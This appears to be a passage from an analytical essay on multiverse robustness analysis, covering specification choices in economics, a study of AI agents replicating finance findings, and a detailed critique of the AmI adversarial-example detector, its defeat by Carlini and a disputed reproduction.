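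An experiment provided an independent check. It had estimated the effect at $1,794, with a 95% interval from $554 to $3,035. All 24 specifications that fit a defended account gave estimates inside this interval, though on average they were about $800 below the experimental estimate. An estimator designed to measure the effect on the trainees themselves roughly halved that gap. Twelve other specifications left out 1975 earnings, which would be acceptable if past earnings had no influence on who entered training. Their estimates all fell below the interval.

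The union result changed the most. Together, the 768 specifications failed a common test of robustness, which compares the average estimate with its sampling error and its variation across specifications. However, all 16 specifications that fit an account gave a significant positive effect of roughly 7% to 11%. In a second sample, from 1985, all 768 specifications gave significant positive effects, but their average was higher than any of the accounts supported.

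This reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because many of the 768 specifications left out schooling or work experience, and few economists would defend a study of wages that did so. Okubo deliberately included these specifications because common software includes them by default. The result is therefore a warning against listing combinations mechanically, and is less informative about a carefully chosen multiverse. It also depends on six causal accounts that Okubo drew up. Under a seventh, in which occupation is first a confounder and later a mediator, no choice of controls in these data gives the right answer.

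Okubo's graphs can't reveal a cause that every account omits. When Okubo added such a cause to a simulation, the estimates shifted by 0.20, and nothing in the multiverse indicated the omission. The graphs also deal mainly with control variables, whereas Ganslmeier and Vlandas found that samples and outcome measures mattered more. A causal graph can't determine, for example, which index of democracy is best.

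### Criticism, persuasion and inference

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse and say that what belongs in it depends on the use. Gelman and three colleagues introduced the method in 2016, mainly as a tool for criticism. For that purpose, it made sense to take options from Durante and colleagues' other papers. A critic may also include analyses that answer different questions, if the original researchers might plausibly have tried them.

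A multiverse can also help persuade sceptics. Rohrer used one to argue that birth order has little effect on personality. For almost all the traits in her study, most specifications gave no significant difference. This works only if the results are fairly uniform and readers accept the list of specifications.

The third use, finding the true answer when nobody knows how best to analyse the data, is the most difficult. Any result from a justified specification is then a possible answer, however rarely it occurs. One bad specification can therefore widen the range, which makes the list even more important. The number of analyses may also give readers false certainty, and hundreds of analyses are hard to criticise when each may have a different fault.

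Despite these problems, Rohrer and colleagues value the method as a reminder that an analysis could have been done differently, but they advise against taking it too seriously.

### Who draws up the list

Researchers can preregister the list of choices to guard against picking only convenient ones. Short and colleagues recommend also recording the rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them, so that readers can look for bias. Okubo suggests registering the causal graphs, including the least favourable one that someone could reasonably defend. But researchers who can guess which specifications will support them can still register those.

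Another remedy is to have other people propose the options. A group of experts can agree on a list, or researchers can collect the analyses from a many-analyst study. In one such study, 73 teams tested the same hypothesis about social policy and disagreed even about the direction of the effect. But teams may interpret the question differently, so crowdsourcing doesn't remove non-equivalent options. Auspurg and Brüderl re-examined an earlier project in which 29 teams analysed football data, and found that the results varied much less among analyses that plausibly addressed the same question.

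One many-analyst project in finance involved 164 teams and took about 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested whether AI agents could do this work. They gave 150 agents running Anthropic's Claude models data on ten years of trading in a large American investment fund and asked them to test six hypotheses. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

The agents disagreed in much the same way as people, often because of a single choice. Those that measured trading volume in dollars found it had grown by about 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found it had fallen by 4.6%. Both can be true if the price rose, so the two measures may not be equivalent. Reviews by other AI agents hardly reduced the disagreement. After seeing the five top-rated reports, many agents switched to the methods in those reports, apparently through imitation rather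 than for any analytical reason.

The agents also considered fewer approaches than people had. All 150 fitted a trend line, and none used an approach that 58% of the human teams in the finance project had chosen. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this. Choices also differed between models. For one hypothesis, 87% of the agents running Claude Sonnet chose one kind of measure, and all of those running Claude Opus chose another.

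Gao and Xiao concluded that many independent agents would mostly repeat one another, so they designed a system that divides the work:

1. One agent reproduces the published result.
2. Another reads the paper, data and code, and lists possible options.
3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid, using Simonsohn and colleagues' criteria. It also chooses the significance test before any new estimates exist.
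4. A fourth runs the chosen combinations, and a fifth checks the code.

Further agents compare the results with what the paper says and write a report.

They applied the system to ten published studies in management, finance and economics. The agents listed 1,857 options, rated 281 invalid, and ran 1,755 specifications. A finding survived in a specification if the estimate had the published sign and p < .05 on the chosen test. Estimates usually had the published sign but often were not significant. In one study, 95% of the estimates had the published sign, but the finding survived in only 3% of the specifications, mostly because the agents used a stricter test. Two findings survived in no specification. The strongest, one of two outcomes in the same study, survived in 78%.

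The agents also found problems that the original researchers had missed or dismissed. In five of the ten papers, an explicit assurance about an analytical choice did not hold up in the paper's own data. The survival rate alone can be misleading. One finding survived in 91 of 192 specifications, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before any effect could have occurred.

Each assessment took a few hours and cost between $28 and $96, so authors or journals could run one routinely. But the ten papers were not a random sample, so they can't show how often published findings are fragile.

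The list also depends on who draws it up, even when a model does it. Gao and Xiao repeated all ten assessments with a model from another company. The second model reached the same overall verdict on six. For one paper, it used a different significance test, and survival rose from 0% to 38%. For another, it never proposed a control for trends that the first model had included in every specification, and survival rose from 10% to 46%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models. Whenever they saw a model miss an important option, the omission made the published finding look more robust.

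## The AmI detector: its claims, its defeat and its reproduction

Specifications for AmI could vary in many ways, including which facial features to use, how strongly to adjust the neurons linked to them, and which photographs to test. *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao, Ma and colleagues, 2018) used one configuration and reported that it detected 94% of adversarial examples on average. In 2019 an attack designed without regard to the detector reduced the detection rate to zero. When other researchers later ran the published configuration, it detected 19% of the altered images in a test where Tao and colleagues had reported 97%.

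AmI is designed to detect adversarial examples aimed at VGG-Face, a neural network that recognises faces. In one example, Tao and colleagues altered a photograph of the actress Isla Fisher until VGG-Face identified her as the actor A.J. Buckley. AmI runs each photograph through two versions of the network, the original and a copy that relies more on facial features. If the two versions give different identities, AmI flags the photograph.

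### Finding the neurons for a nose

Tao and colleagues used four features: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. A program outlines the parts of each face, and a person labels the outlines. AmI then looks for the neurons that respond to each feature by comparing their activations, the numbers that neurons pass on to the next layer. For the nose, it works as follows:

1. Paste other people's noses onto a face. In each layer, list the neurons whose activation changes by more than the median for that layer.
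2. Paste the original nose onto other people's faces. List the neurons whose activation differs from that for the original photograph by no more than the median.
3. Keep the neurons that appear on both lists.

Tao and colleagues call the neurons that remain witnesses. In symbols, let $\Delta^{\text{swap}}_j$ be the change in neuron $j$ when the nose changes and the face stays, and $\Delta^{\text{keep}}_j$ the change when the face changes and the nose stays. The witnesses in a layer are

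$$\{j : \Delta^{\text{swap}}_j > \text{median}(\Delta^{\text{swap}})\} \cap \{j : \Delta^{\text{keep}}_j \le \text{median}(\Delta^{\text{keep}})\}.$$

The list from step 1 includes neurons that respond to noses but also to many other things, and the list from step 2 includes neurons that hardly respond to anything. Keeping only the neurons on both lists should leave those that change only when the nose changes. Tao and colleagues repeated the procedure on ten photographs and took a majority vote.

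The layers of VGG-Face have between 64 and 4,096 neurons, but no feature has more than 19 witnesses in any of them. Roughly half of a layer passes each test by definition, so if the two tests were unrelated, about a quarter of the neurons would pass both. The number of witnesses is probably small because neurons that react strongly to a new nose also tend to react strongly to a new face.

To check the witnesses, Tao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell from the witnesses' activations whether a picture contained the feature. On photographs from the collection used for training, it was right 93.5% to 99% of the time, depending on the feature, compared with 83% to 95.5% for a classifier that used one of VGG-Face's last layers. The witnesses therefore carry information about facial features. But the test measures whether a nose is present, and they argue elsewhere in the paper that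 presence is the wrong thing to look for because a face recogniser has to tell one nose from another, which is why they swap noses instead of covering them with a rectangle.

### Strengthening some neurons and weakening the rest

AmI builds the altered network without any further training. It adjusts activations layer by layer as each photograph passes through. Within a layer, let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation of the witnesses' activations. A neuron that is not a witness, and whose activation $v$ is above $\mu$, gets the weaker activation

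$$v' = e^{-\frac{v-\mu}{\alpha\sigma}}\, v.$$

Tao and colleagues set α to 100, which makes this adjustment small. A neuron one standard deviation above the mean keeps 99% of its activation, and a neuron ten standard deviations above it keeps about 90%. But the effects can build up, because each layer takes the previous layer's output as input.

They count a further step as part of weakening. In some layers each neuron produces a grid of values, one for each region of the picture. In the pooling layers, which condense the picture, AmI trims the edges off the non-witness neurons' grids and stretches the rest back to the original size. In one layer it cuts a 28-by-28 grid to 24 by 24 and enlarges it again. Because so few neurons are witnesses, this distorts almost the whole layer, regardless of α.

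Every witness gets a stronger activation:

$$v' = \epsilon v + \left(1 - e^{-\frac{v-\min}{\beta\sigma}}\right) v.$$

Here min is presumably the smallest activation among the layer's witnesses, though Tao and colleagues don't spell this out. They set ε to 1.15, so each witness grows by at least 15%. The second term adds up to another 100%, and β determines how quickly it does so. A smaller β means more strengthening, as these multipliers show:

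| Distance of the activation above the minimum | β = 60 | β = 8 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 1.17 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1.23 | 1.61 | 1.78 |
| 10 standard deviations | 1.30 | 1.86 | 2.01 |

AmI outputs a yes or a no instead of a score, so it has no threshold to adjust, but changing β has much the same effect. Lowering β makes the altered network differ more from the original, so the two should disagree more often on both adversarial and harmless photographs. A report of the detection rate at one value of β therefore also needs to give the false positive rate at that value.

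The published value of β is 60. Tao and colleagues chose β and ε using 100 harmless photographs that were not in the test set, so by this account they did not fit β to the attacks. Harmless photographs can show that a setting causes too many false alarms, but not whether it catches attacks.

### The published results

Tao and colleagues used seven attacks and made 100 adversarial examples for each test. Two attacks add something visible to the photograph, either a patch or a pair of glasses. Three, from Carlini and Wagner (C&W), limit the number of altered pixels, the overall size of the change and the change to any one pixel, respectively. The last two are FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps.

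For comparison, they ran feature squeezing, an earlier detector that simplifies an image, for instance by reducing its range of colours, and checks whether the prediction changes. They also ran AmI with only the weakening or only the strengthening. The table gives detection rates in per cent. Where a cell has two numbers, the left one is for attacks aimed at the first name on the network's list of people, and the right one is for attacks aimed at the name after the correct one.

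| Attack | Feature squeezing | Weakening only | Strengthening only | AmI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 77 / 71 | 94 / 97 | 8 / 19 | 97 / 98 |
| Glasses | 73 / 58 | 71 / 76 | 16 / 19 | 85 / 85 |
| C&W, few pixels | 68 / 65 | 83 / 89 | 90 / 94 | 91 / 95 |
| C&W, small overall change | 60 / 50 | 99 / 97 | 97 / 100 | 99 / 99 |
| C&W, small change per pixel | 42 / 37 | 97 / 96 | 76 / 87 | 97 / 100 |
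| FGSM | 36 | 86 | 46 | 91 |
| BIM | 20 | 87 | 41 | 90 |
| **False positive rate** | 23.3 | 7.9 | 2.3 | 9.9 |

AmI detected an average of 94% of adversarial examples across its twelve tests, against 55% for feature squeezing. Its false positive rate was 9.91%. All ten false positive rates in the paper's table equal a whole number divided by 343, so Tao and colleagues probably used 343 harmless photographs, of which AmI flagged 34.

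They also report a false positive rate of 8.97% on 1,000 photographs from a separate collection, CelebA. No whole number of photographs out of 1,000 gives 8.97%, so they must have left some out of the calculation, which is another choice that a reader can't see. The effect is probably small.

Ma and Ye were therefore wrong to write that AmI's test set contained only adversarial examples. They may have been thinking of the images released with the code.

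Weakening the non-witness neurons accounted for most of the detection of patch and glasses attacks, as strengthening the witnesses alone caught at most 19% of them. A reviewer for NIPS (now NeurIPS) found this puzzling. In the published reviews of *Attacks Meet Interpretability* (2018), the reviewer pointed out that only the ratio between witnesses and other neurons ought to matter, so strengthening one group should do about as much as weakening the other.

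The trimming and stretching may explain the difference, since strengthening has no equivalent step. Tao and colleagues did not test trimming and stretching separately. If they account for much of the detection, AmI works partly by distorting the network's representation of the face, which is closer to feature squeezing than to an explanation.

They did test the choice of witnesses. In the following table, the detection rates are averages over the same twelve tests.

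| Witnesses | Average detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All four features, both lists | 93.9% | 9.9% |
| Without the left eye | 91.5% | 18.4% |
| Without the right eye | 90.3% | 18.1% |
| Without the nose | 93.3% | 27.4% |
| Without the mouth | 90.6% | 21.0% |
| Only the list from swapping the feature | 94.7% | 20.4% |
| Only the list from keeping the feature | 90.4% | 30.6% |

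Dropping a feature hardly changes AmI's average detection rate, but it doubles or nearly triples the false positive rate. Without the nose, AmI flags more than a quarter of the harmless photographs. Tao and colleagues conclude that AmI is robust to the choice of witnesses, but the false positive rates in the table support the opposite conclusion. When they discuss the two lists, however, they reject using either one alone because of false alarms.

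Another reviewer asked what would happen with different sets of features and why the procedure used only ten photographs. None of the three reviewers asked how the results varied with α, β or ε, or what an attacker who knew about the detector could do.

### Carlini's evaluation

The conference gave the paper a spotlight, a distinction for about the top 3% of submissions. A few months later, Nicholas Carlini, co-creator of the C&W attacks, responded with *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019), whose abstract is the single word "No."

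Carlini repeated an oblivious attack until the detector passed the image, which took a median of 25 attempts. This always succeeded eventually, so AmI detected 0% of the resulting adversarial examples, a lower rate than that at which it flagged harmless photographs.

Carlini's result doesn't contradict the published 94%. Tao and colleagues tested each altered photograph once, while Carlini measured whether an attacker who could keep trying would get through. His attack took a median of 25 attempts, so AmI stopped most of the individual tries. Carlini's figure is more relevant to a face recognition system that lets people try again.

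Carlini also complained that the paper had no threat model, which made it hard to say what would count as breaking the defence. Its authors told Carlini privately that they had meant to allow changes of at most 0.01 per pixel. Most earlier work allowed 8/255, or about 0.031, as Carlini notes in another version of his own critique. His attack stayed within the 0.01 limit.

Carlini chose an oblivious attack to show that AmI failed even against a weak opponent. According to a footnote, Carlini also didn't want to use Caffe, the older deep-learning framework that the detector ran in. Carlini expected an adaptive attack to succeed with far fewer attempts, and warned researchers not to rely on oblivious attacks to argue that a defence is secure.

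### A different β for every attack

Carlini's evaluation did not change AmI's settings. In October 2023, Ma, Ye and Mehnaz reported in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* that the results depended heavily on those settings, and that with another setting AmI could still detect Carlini's attack. (Qian Ma is not the Shiqing Ma who worked on AmI.) Qian Ma withdrew the paper nine days after posting it, but returned to the subject with Ye in 2025.

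Ma and Ye ran the detector in Caffe, using what they describe as the same code and data as Tao and colleagues. At β = 60 they got much lower detection rates. They then changed β separately for each test until the result agreed with the published one. The table compares their figures, in per cent, with those from the original paper.

| Attack | AmI, published | Weakening only, published | Strengthening only, published | AmI at β = 60, Ma and Ye | β that matched the published figure |
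|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, first name | 97 | 94 | 8 | 19 | 8 |
| Patch, next name | 98 | 97 | 19 | 40 | 8 |
| Glasses, first name | 85 | 71 | 16 | 36 | 19 |
| Glasses, next name | 85 | 76 | 19 | 44 | 16.5 |
| FGSM | 91 | 86 | 46 | 66 | 12 |
| BIM | 90 | 87 | 41 | 61 | 14 |

Chance can't explain gaps this large, even with only 100 images per test. Ma and Ye conclude that Tao and colleagues got their high detection rates by adjusting β without disclosing it. They also object that the original paper never defines β.

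The second complaint is at most half right. Tao and colleagues don't describe β in words, but they give the formula in which it appears, its value and how they chose it.

The accusation of undisclosed tuning is more serious, and the matching figures don't prove it. If the detection rate rises gradually as β falls, from 19% at β = 60 to nearly 100% at some very small value, then some β in between gives 97%, and anyone who tries enough values will find it. The same search would have matched a published figure of 50% or 80%, because a match is almost guaranteed when β can be adjusted separately for each result.

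A stronger check would be whether a single β reproduces all the detection rates and the false positive rate together. The six tests needed five different values, from 8 to 19, so no single value appears to fit. Tao and colleagues may have used several values, or the reproduction may differ from the original in some way unrelated to β. Tao and colleagues report one false positive rate for each of their two collections of harmless photographs, whereas several values of β would normally have produced several rates for each. Ma and Ye give no false positive rates for the values that matched.

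There is good reason to suspect another difference. Weakening does not involve β, and on its own it caught 94% of the first-name patch attacks in the original paper. Adding strengthening at β = 60 did not lower the published detection rate in any of the twelve tests. Yet the complete detector caught only 19% when Ma and Ye ran it. If weakening had worked as well for them as it did for Tao and colleagues, they should have detected close to 94% or more at β = 60.

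The ranking of the attacks also suggests that weakening, or perhaps just the trimming and stretching, had little effect in the detector that produced Ma and Ye's results, although there are only six detection rates to compare. At β = 60, the first-name patch attack was the hardest to catch, followed by the two glasses attacks and the other patch attack, then BIM, and FGSM was the easiest. In the original paper, strengthening alone gives the same order, apart from a tie, but with weakening alone the patch attacks were the easiest to catch.

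If so, Ma and Ye may have lowered β until extra strengthening made up for weakening that wasn't working. They would still have found a real weakness, which is that two groups with the same code and stated settings got very different detectors. But the hyperparameter they blamed would not be the cause.

The public code gives no sign of separate β values for different attacks. In the accompanying instructions, Tao and colleagues tell users to change the location of the attack images to test another attack, but do not mention changing β. Ma and Ye report that Carlini's modified copy of the code also sets β to 60. This evidence fits the paper's account but can't show which settings produced the published table.

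The release includes images for all seven attacks, so someone could quickly run weakening alone on the patch images to see whether it catches about 94% of them. A much lower figure would show that β is not the main problem.

The AmI team does not appear to have replied in print. The first author's publication list, Purdue University's *Publications*, links to the paper, slides, poster and code for AmI but includes no response to Carlini. The list ends in 2024, so it could not include a response to Ma and Ye's later paper.

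### Error rates at β = 60 and β = 5

Ma and Ye also tested whether a different β would defeat Carlini's attack. Carlini had released code but not the altered images, so they used the code to make 6,705 images of their own. They sorted the results by what each version of the network made of the face:

| Original network | Altered network | Does AmI flag it? | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
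| Right | Right | No | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | The same wrong name | No | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | A different wrong name | Yes | 6 | 1,320 |
| **Total** | | | **4,264** | **6,705** |

An attack succeeds against the original network only if that network gets the name wrong. At β = 60 this happened for 4 + 3 + 6 = 13 images, and AmI flagged ten of them. At β = 5 it happened for 1,320, and AmI flagged every one:

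$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{10}{13} \approx 77\% \quad (\beta = 60), \qquad \frac{1320}{1320} = 100\% \quad (\beta = 5).$$

Ma and Ye present the 100% detection rate as evidence that AmI can resist Carlini's attack. They illustrate the change with the three images that AmI missed at β = 60 and flagged at β = 5. The 0% detection rate they report for β = 60 covers only these three images and excludes the ten that AmI caught at that setting.

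The other rows show the price. Of the images that the original network labelled correctly, AmI flagged

$$\frac{10}{4251} \approx 0.2\% \quad (\beta = 60), \qquad \frac{4948}{5385} \approx 92\% \quad (\beta = 5).$$

Ma and Ye recommend that researchers report false positives as well as missed attacks, but they don't calculate these percentages. At β = 5, the altered network identified the right person in only 437 of 6,705 cases (6.5%). Its output therefore differed from the original network's on nearly every input, so AmI resembled a detector that flags everything.

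The 92% was measured on images from failed attacks rather than clean photographs, so it isn't a false positive rate in the usual sense. An operator might want these images flagged, since somebody had tampered with them. Clean photographs might also be flagged less often, because the tampering could have made the images more likely to confuse the altered network. Ma and Ye don't provide the figure that would settle this, the rate for clean photographs at β = 5. Still, it would be surprising if the detector flagged 92% of these images but only a tenth of clean photographs, given how much β = 5 changes the network.

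The figure for β = 60 is also odd. Tao and colleagues' detector flagged 9.91% of clean photographs, while Ma and Ye's flagged 0.2% of photographs that someone had tried to turn into adversarial examples. Tampered images should, if anything, be flagged more often. In the original paper, strengthening alone had a false positive rate of 2.3%, and weakening alone 7.9%. The 0.2% rate therefore again suggests that the reproduced detector was weaker than the published one, whatever its β.

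A larger problem is that β cannot affect the original network, which AmI runs without any adjustment. The network should therefore make the same number of mistakes on the same images at either setting. Instead it made 13 at β = 60 and 1,320 at β = 5. The β = 60 column has 2,441 fewer images, but these could account for the gap only if the network got about 54% of them wrong, compared with 0.3% of the 4,264 that remained. If those 4,264 were a random sample of the images at β = 5, they would have contained roughly 840 mistakes.

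Ma and Ye's only comment on the smaller total is that 4,264 attacks "were carried out successfully". Their table shows that all but 13 of these failed to fool the original network, so "successfully" may mean only that the program finished running. The program may have dropped images in some systematic way, or the two runs may have used different copies of VGG-Face. Either way, the two columns don't compare the same detector on the same images with only β changed. The 77% is also imprecise, since it is based on 13 images and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 95%.

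The two columns support the direction of the effect, which already follows from the formula. A small β makes AmI flag far more inputs, both adversarial and benign. The columns don't reliably measure how much detection an operator would gain, or how many more false alarms there would be, at any β between 5 and 60.

### Operating systems and frameworks

Ma and Ye say that AmI's performance also depends heavily on the operating system and the deep-learning framework. They support this with a table of results for individual images in three environments. VGG-Face's labels for people are numbers, and each cell below gives the original network's prediction followed by the altered network's.

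| Correct answer | Windows, PyTorch | Linux, Caffe | Mac, PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 202 | 202, 2501 (false alarm) | 18, 18 (missed) | 18, 18 (missed) |
| 441 | 441, 717 (false alarm) | 2282, 2282 (missed) | 2282, 2282 (missed) |
| 1997 | 32, 845 (caught) | 32, 32 (missed) | 32, 722 (caught) |
| 2557 | 0, 2557 (caught) | 0, 0 (missed) | 0, 2557 (caught) |
| 2230 | 2230, 845 (false alarm) | | |
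| 2275 | 1550, 1559 (caught) | | |

AmI's results look different across the environments. With Caffe, it missed all four adversarial examples. With PyTorch on a Mac, it caught two of four. With PyTorch on Windows, it caught all three images that fooled the original network, but it also flagged the three that didn't. Ma and Ye give the Windows result as two out of three. They seem to have counted the image of person 2275 as a miss, even though the two networks disagreed about it, which meets AmI's definition of an adversarial example. One of the two numbers may be a misprint.

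No environment has more than four adversarial examples, so a single image changes the detection rate by at least 25 percentage points. Ma and Ye don't explain how they chose the images or state which β they used for this table, although their other results show how much the choice of β matters.

In the first two rows, the original network recognised persons 202 and 441 on Windows but not in the other two environments, so these images are adversarial examples in some environments but not others. A difference in AmI's detection rate can therefore come from the face classifier, the detector or both. Ma and Ye suggest that the Caffe and PyTorch copies of VGG-Face differ in accuracy, which would make the framework comparison partly a comparison of two classifiers. But the original network gave identical answers in Caffe on Linux and in PyTorch on a Mac, and different ones in PyTorch on Windows.

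The images for persons 1997 and 2557 are better evidence of a problem in the detector, because the original network misclassified each one the same way in all three environments. AmI detected both with PyTorch, on Windows and on the Mac, and missed both with Caffe. One would expect this if the framework affected the detector and the operating system didn't, but the evidence is only two images.

It also assumes that each row shows the same image throughout, which is not certain. Elsewhere in the paper, Ma and Ye list an image of person 202 that the original network, running in Caffe, took for person 1674, but here the answer in Caffe is 18. They may have used more than one altered photograph of the same person, or made new ones on each computer. If they made new ones, even the differences between the original network's answers would be little evidence about the platform's effect.

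The table also can't separate the effect of the framework from that of the operating system, because Ma and Ye ran Caffe only on Linux and PyTorch only on Windows and the Mac. Separating them would require running both frameworks on at least two operating systems, with the same images, β and VGG-Face weights.

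## Do other explanation-based detectors share the problem?

AmI has an unusual design, so other explanation-based detectors may not share its faults. Ma and Ye cite four others, all from 2019 and 2020, but ran only AmI. Those four work with general image classifiers instead of face recognition models, and each uses explanations differently.

### Spread of attributions

Leave-one-out attribution measures how much a network's confidence in its answer falls when someone blanks out a single pixel. If $x_{(i)}$ is the image with pixel $i$ set to zero and $c$ is the predicted class, the pixel's score is

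$$\phi_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c.$$

In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) noticed that these scores vary more within an adversarial image than within an ordinary one. They suspect that attacks tend to push images into an unstable region near the border between two classes. Their detector measures the spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The full version, ML-LOO, does the same for neurons in the middle layers and combines the results with a logistic regression fitted to 1,000 adversarial images and the 1,000 originals.

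At a 5% false positive rate, ML-LOO caught 98% of C&W examples on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet. The C&W attack has a setting for how confidently the network should give the wrong answer, which seems to have been 0 for these images. When Yang and colleagues then trained the detector on images with settings from 1 to 29, it caught 42% of new images from the same range and 21% of images with the setting at 0.

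The 21% probably refers to the same test images as the 98%. A comparison detector got identical figures in both tests, to the last printed digit, so apparently only the training images had changed. The FGSM results show the same pattern. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false positive rate for ML-LOO and for two detectors that don't use explanations, LID and Mahalanobis, which examine where an image's activations lie relative to those of other images.

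| Test attack | Training attack | ML-LOO | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | C&W | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| C&W | C&W, mixed confidence | 21% | 6% | 10% |
| FGSM | FGSM | 99% | 82% | 16% |
| FGSM | C&W | 14% | 17% | 22% |

The choice of training attack therefore matters a lot, including for detectors that don't use explanations. Yang and colleagues write that ML-LOO, when trained on C&W, has a significantly higher detection rate on unfamiliar attacks at low false positive rates, but for FGSM it did worst of the three.

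In an appendix, they replaced the interquartile range with two other measures of spread, which worked nearly as well, and replaced leave-one-out with another attribution method, which worked less well. They did not vary the value that replaces a blanked-out pixel or run an adaptive attack.

### SHAP signatures

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai, 2019) applies this rule to neurons near the end of the classifier. On CIFAR-10, 64 neurons and ten classes give 640 contributions for each image, and a small neural network learns to tell adversarial images from ordinary ones using these numbers.

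Fidel and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. When they left one attack at a time out of the training set and tested on it, the overall AUCs were 0.965 and 0.973. ML-LOO did much worse on unfamiliar attacks, but its test was harder because Yang and colleagues trained on only one attack, while Fidel and colleagues trained on all but one.

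Some choices are hard to see in these results. Their SHAP program calculates contributions relative to a set of background images, and they don't state which images or how many. Their CIFAR-10 test set has 9,339 ordinary images. The classifier's accuracy on the full 10,000 is 93.39%, so they seem to have dropped the 661 images that it got wrong. Explanations for those images may look more like explanations for attacks, in which case including them would lower the AUC.

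Fidel and colleagues leave adaptive attacks, and whether the detector transfers to other classifiers, for future work. They say an adaptive attack isn't trivial because the SHAP calculation isn't differentiable, so an attacker has no gradient to follow.

### An ensemble of explanations

A detector that relies on one explanation method may be easier to fool than one that uses several. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) therefore combined four gradient-based methods in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*. They trained a separate neural network on each kind of explanation and a fifth on the raw image, then fed the five outputs to a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

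When the attacker knew the classifier but not the detector, the detector's AUC was at least 0.98 for all eight attacks on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The explanations didn't add much on Fashion-MNIST, where the network given only the raw image had AUCs from 0.96 to 1.00. They made a clearer difference on CIFAR-10, where the raw-image network reached only 0.83 against the DeepFool attack and the ensemble reached 0.98.

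This detector's performance also depends on the attacks used to train it. A version that Wang and colleagues trained only on FGSM had an AUC of 0.49 against C&W on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. Adding DeepFool to the training set raised the AUC to at least 0.98. A defender can therefore fix the weakness if they know what kinds of attack to expect.

Of the four groups, only Wang and colleagues attacked their own detector. They made images that fooled one of the five networks and tried them on the whole ensemble. Between 26% and 45% escaped detection, and about a tenth of those, or roughly 3% to 5% of all the images, also fooled the classifier. This was a mild adaptive attack, since it never targeted the complete detector. Wang and colleagues chose it because a random forest has no gradient and they knew of no direct attack on one. But Yang and colleagues' experiments include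 an attack that needs only a model's decisions, so the lack of a gradient may only slow an attacker down.

### Masking the most important pixels

The simplest of the four designs is the most similar to AmI because it also compares two predictions. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) finds the pixels that contributed most to a prediction, blanks them out, and treats the image as suspicious if the label changes. The idea is that a small number of pixels cause an adversarial example's wrong label, while an ordinary photo of a dog is still classified as a dog without a few of its pixels.

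The main setting is the share of pixels to mask. On ImageNet, masking the top 0.4% changed the labels of 71% to 97% of adversarial images, depending on the attack. For images with a visible adversarial patch, the figure was 98% or more. Masking 0.4% also changed the labels of 33% of unaltered photographs, and masking only 0.1% still changed the labels of 18%.

Jha and colleagues nevertheless describe ordinary images as robust to masking. They plot results for many masking levels, so readers can see the trade-off. Tao and colleagues did not provide a comparable plot for β.

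Jha and colleagues argue that an attacker would have to defeat the classifier and the explanation at the same time, and that current attacks couldn't do this. But a few months earlier, *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) had demonstrated attacks that produce both a chosen wrong label and a chosen explanation. It didn't establish whether such attacks would also survive the masking, and Jha and colleagues didn't test any.

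### Newer detectors

Recent explanation-based detectors seem to be scarce. *CausAdv* (2024) presents one that looks for anomalies in how much a prediction depends on each of a network's filters, and reports catching every BIM example on ImageNet. It offers several detection strategies, so that if one does poorly against an attack, another may succeed. As with a separate β for each attack, reporting the best result for each attack may overstate what any single strategy would achieve, because an operator doesn't know which attack is coming.

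Some detectors that don't use explanations now get broader tests. Zhou and colleagues varied the perturbation bound from 1/255 to 8/255, the batch size from 10 to 80, and the share of adversarial images in a batch from 20% to 100%. They also ran an adaptive attack. The table below compares these tests with the detection experiments on the four older designs.

| Detector | What the authors varied | Adaptive attack |
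|---|---|---|
| ML-LOO (Yang and colleagues) | Training attack, attack confidence, measure of spread, attribution method | No |
| SHAP signatures (Fidel and colleagues) | Training attacks, attack settings | No |
| Ensemble (Wang and colleagues) | Training attacks, kind of explanation | Partial |
| Masking (Jha and colleagues) | Share of pixels masked, patch size | No |
| Batch test (Zhou and colleagues) | Bound, batch size, share of adversarial images | Yes |

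None of these experiments compares platforms.

### Settings inside the explanation

An explanation method has its own settings, which a detector inherits. Integrated gradients, which Jha and colleagues and the ensemble both use, starts from a baseline image $x'$ and adds up the gradients on the way to the real image $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

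The choice of baseline can change which pixel looks important. Suppose a classifier scores two-pixel images with $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, and an image has a black first pixel (0) and a white second pixel (1). With a black baseline, the attributions are 0 and 1, so the second pixel matters most. With a white baseline, they are −2 and 0, so the second pixel doesn't matter. A detector that masks important pixels would treat this image differently depending on the baseline. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) describes the choice of baseline as a source of ambiguity and inconsistency, and proposes using adversarial examples as baselines instead.

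Smoothing the gradients adds more settings. Liu and colleagues describe raw gradients as usually unstable and noisy, and explain that SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the gradients of many copies of an image, each slightly altered with added noise. Researchers must choose how many copies to make and how much noise to add.

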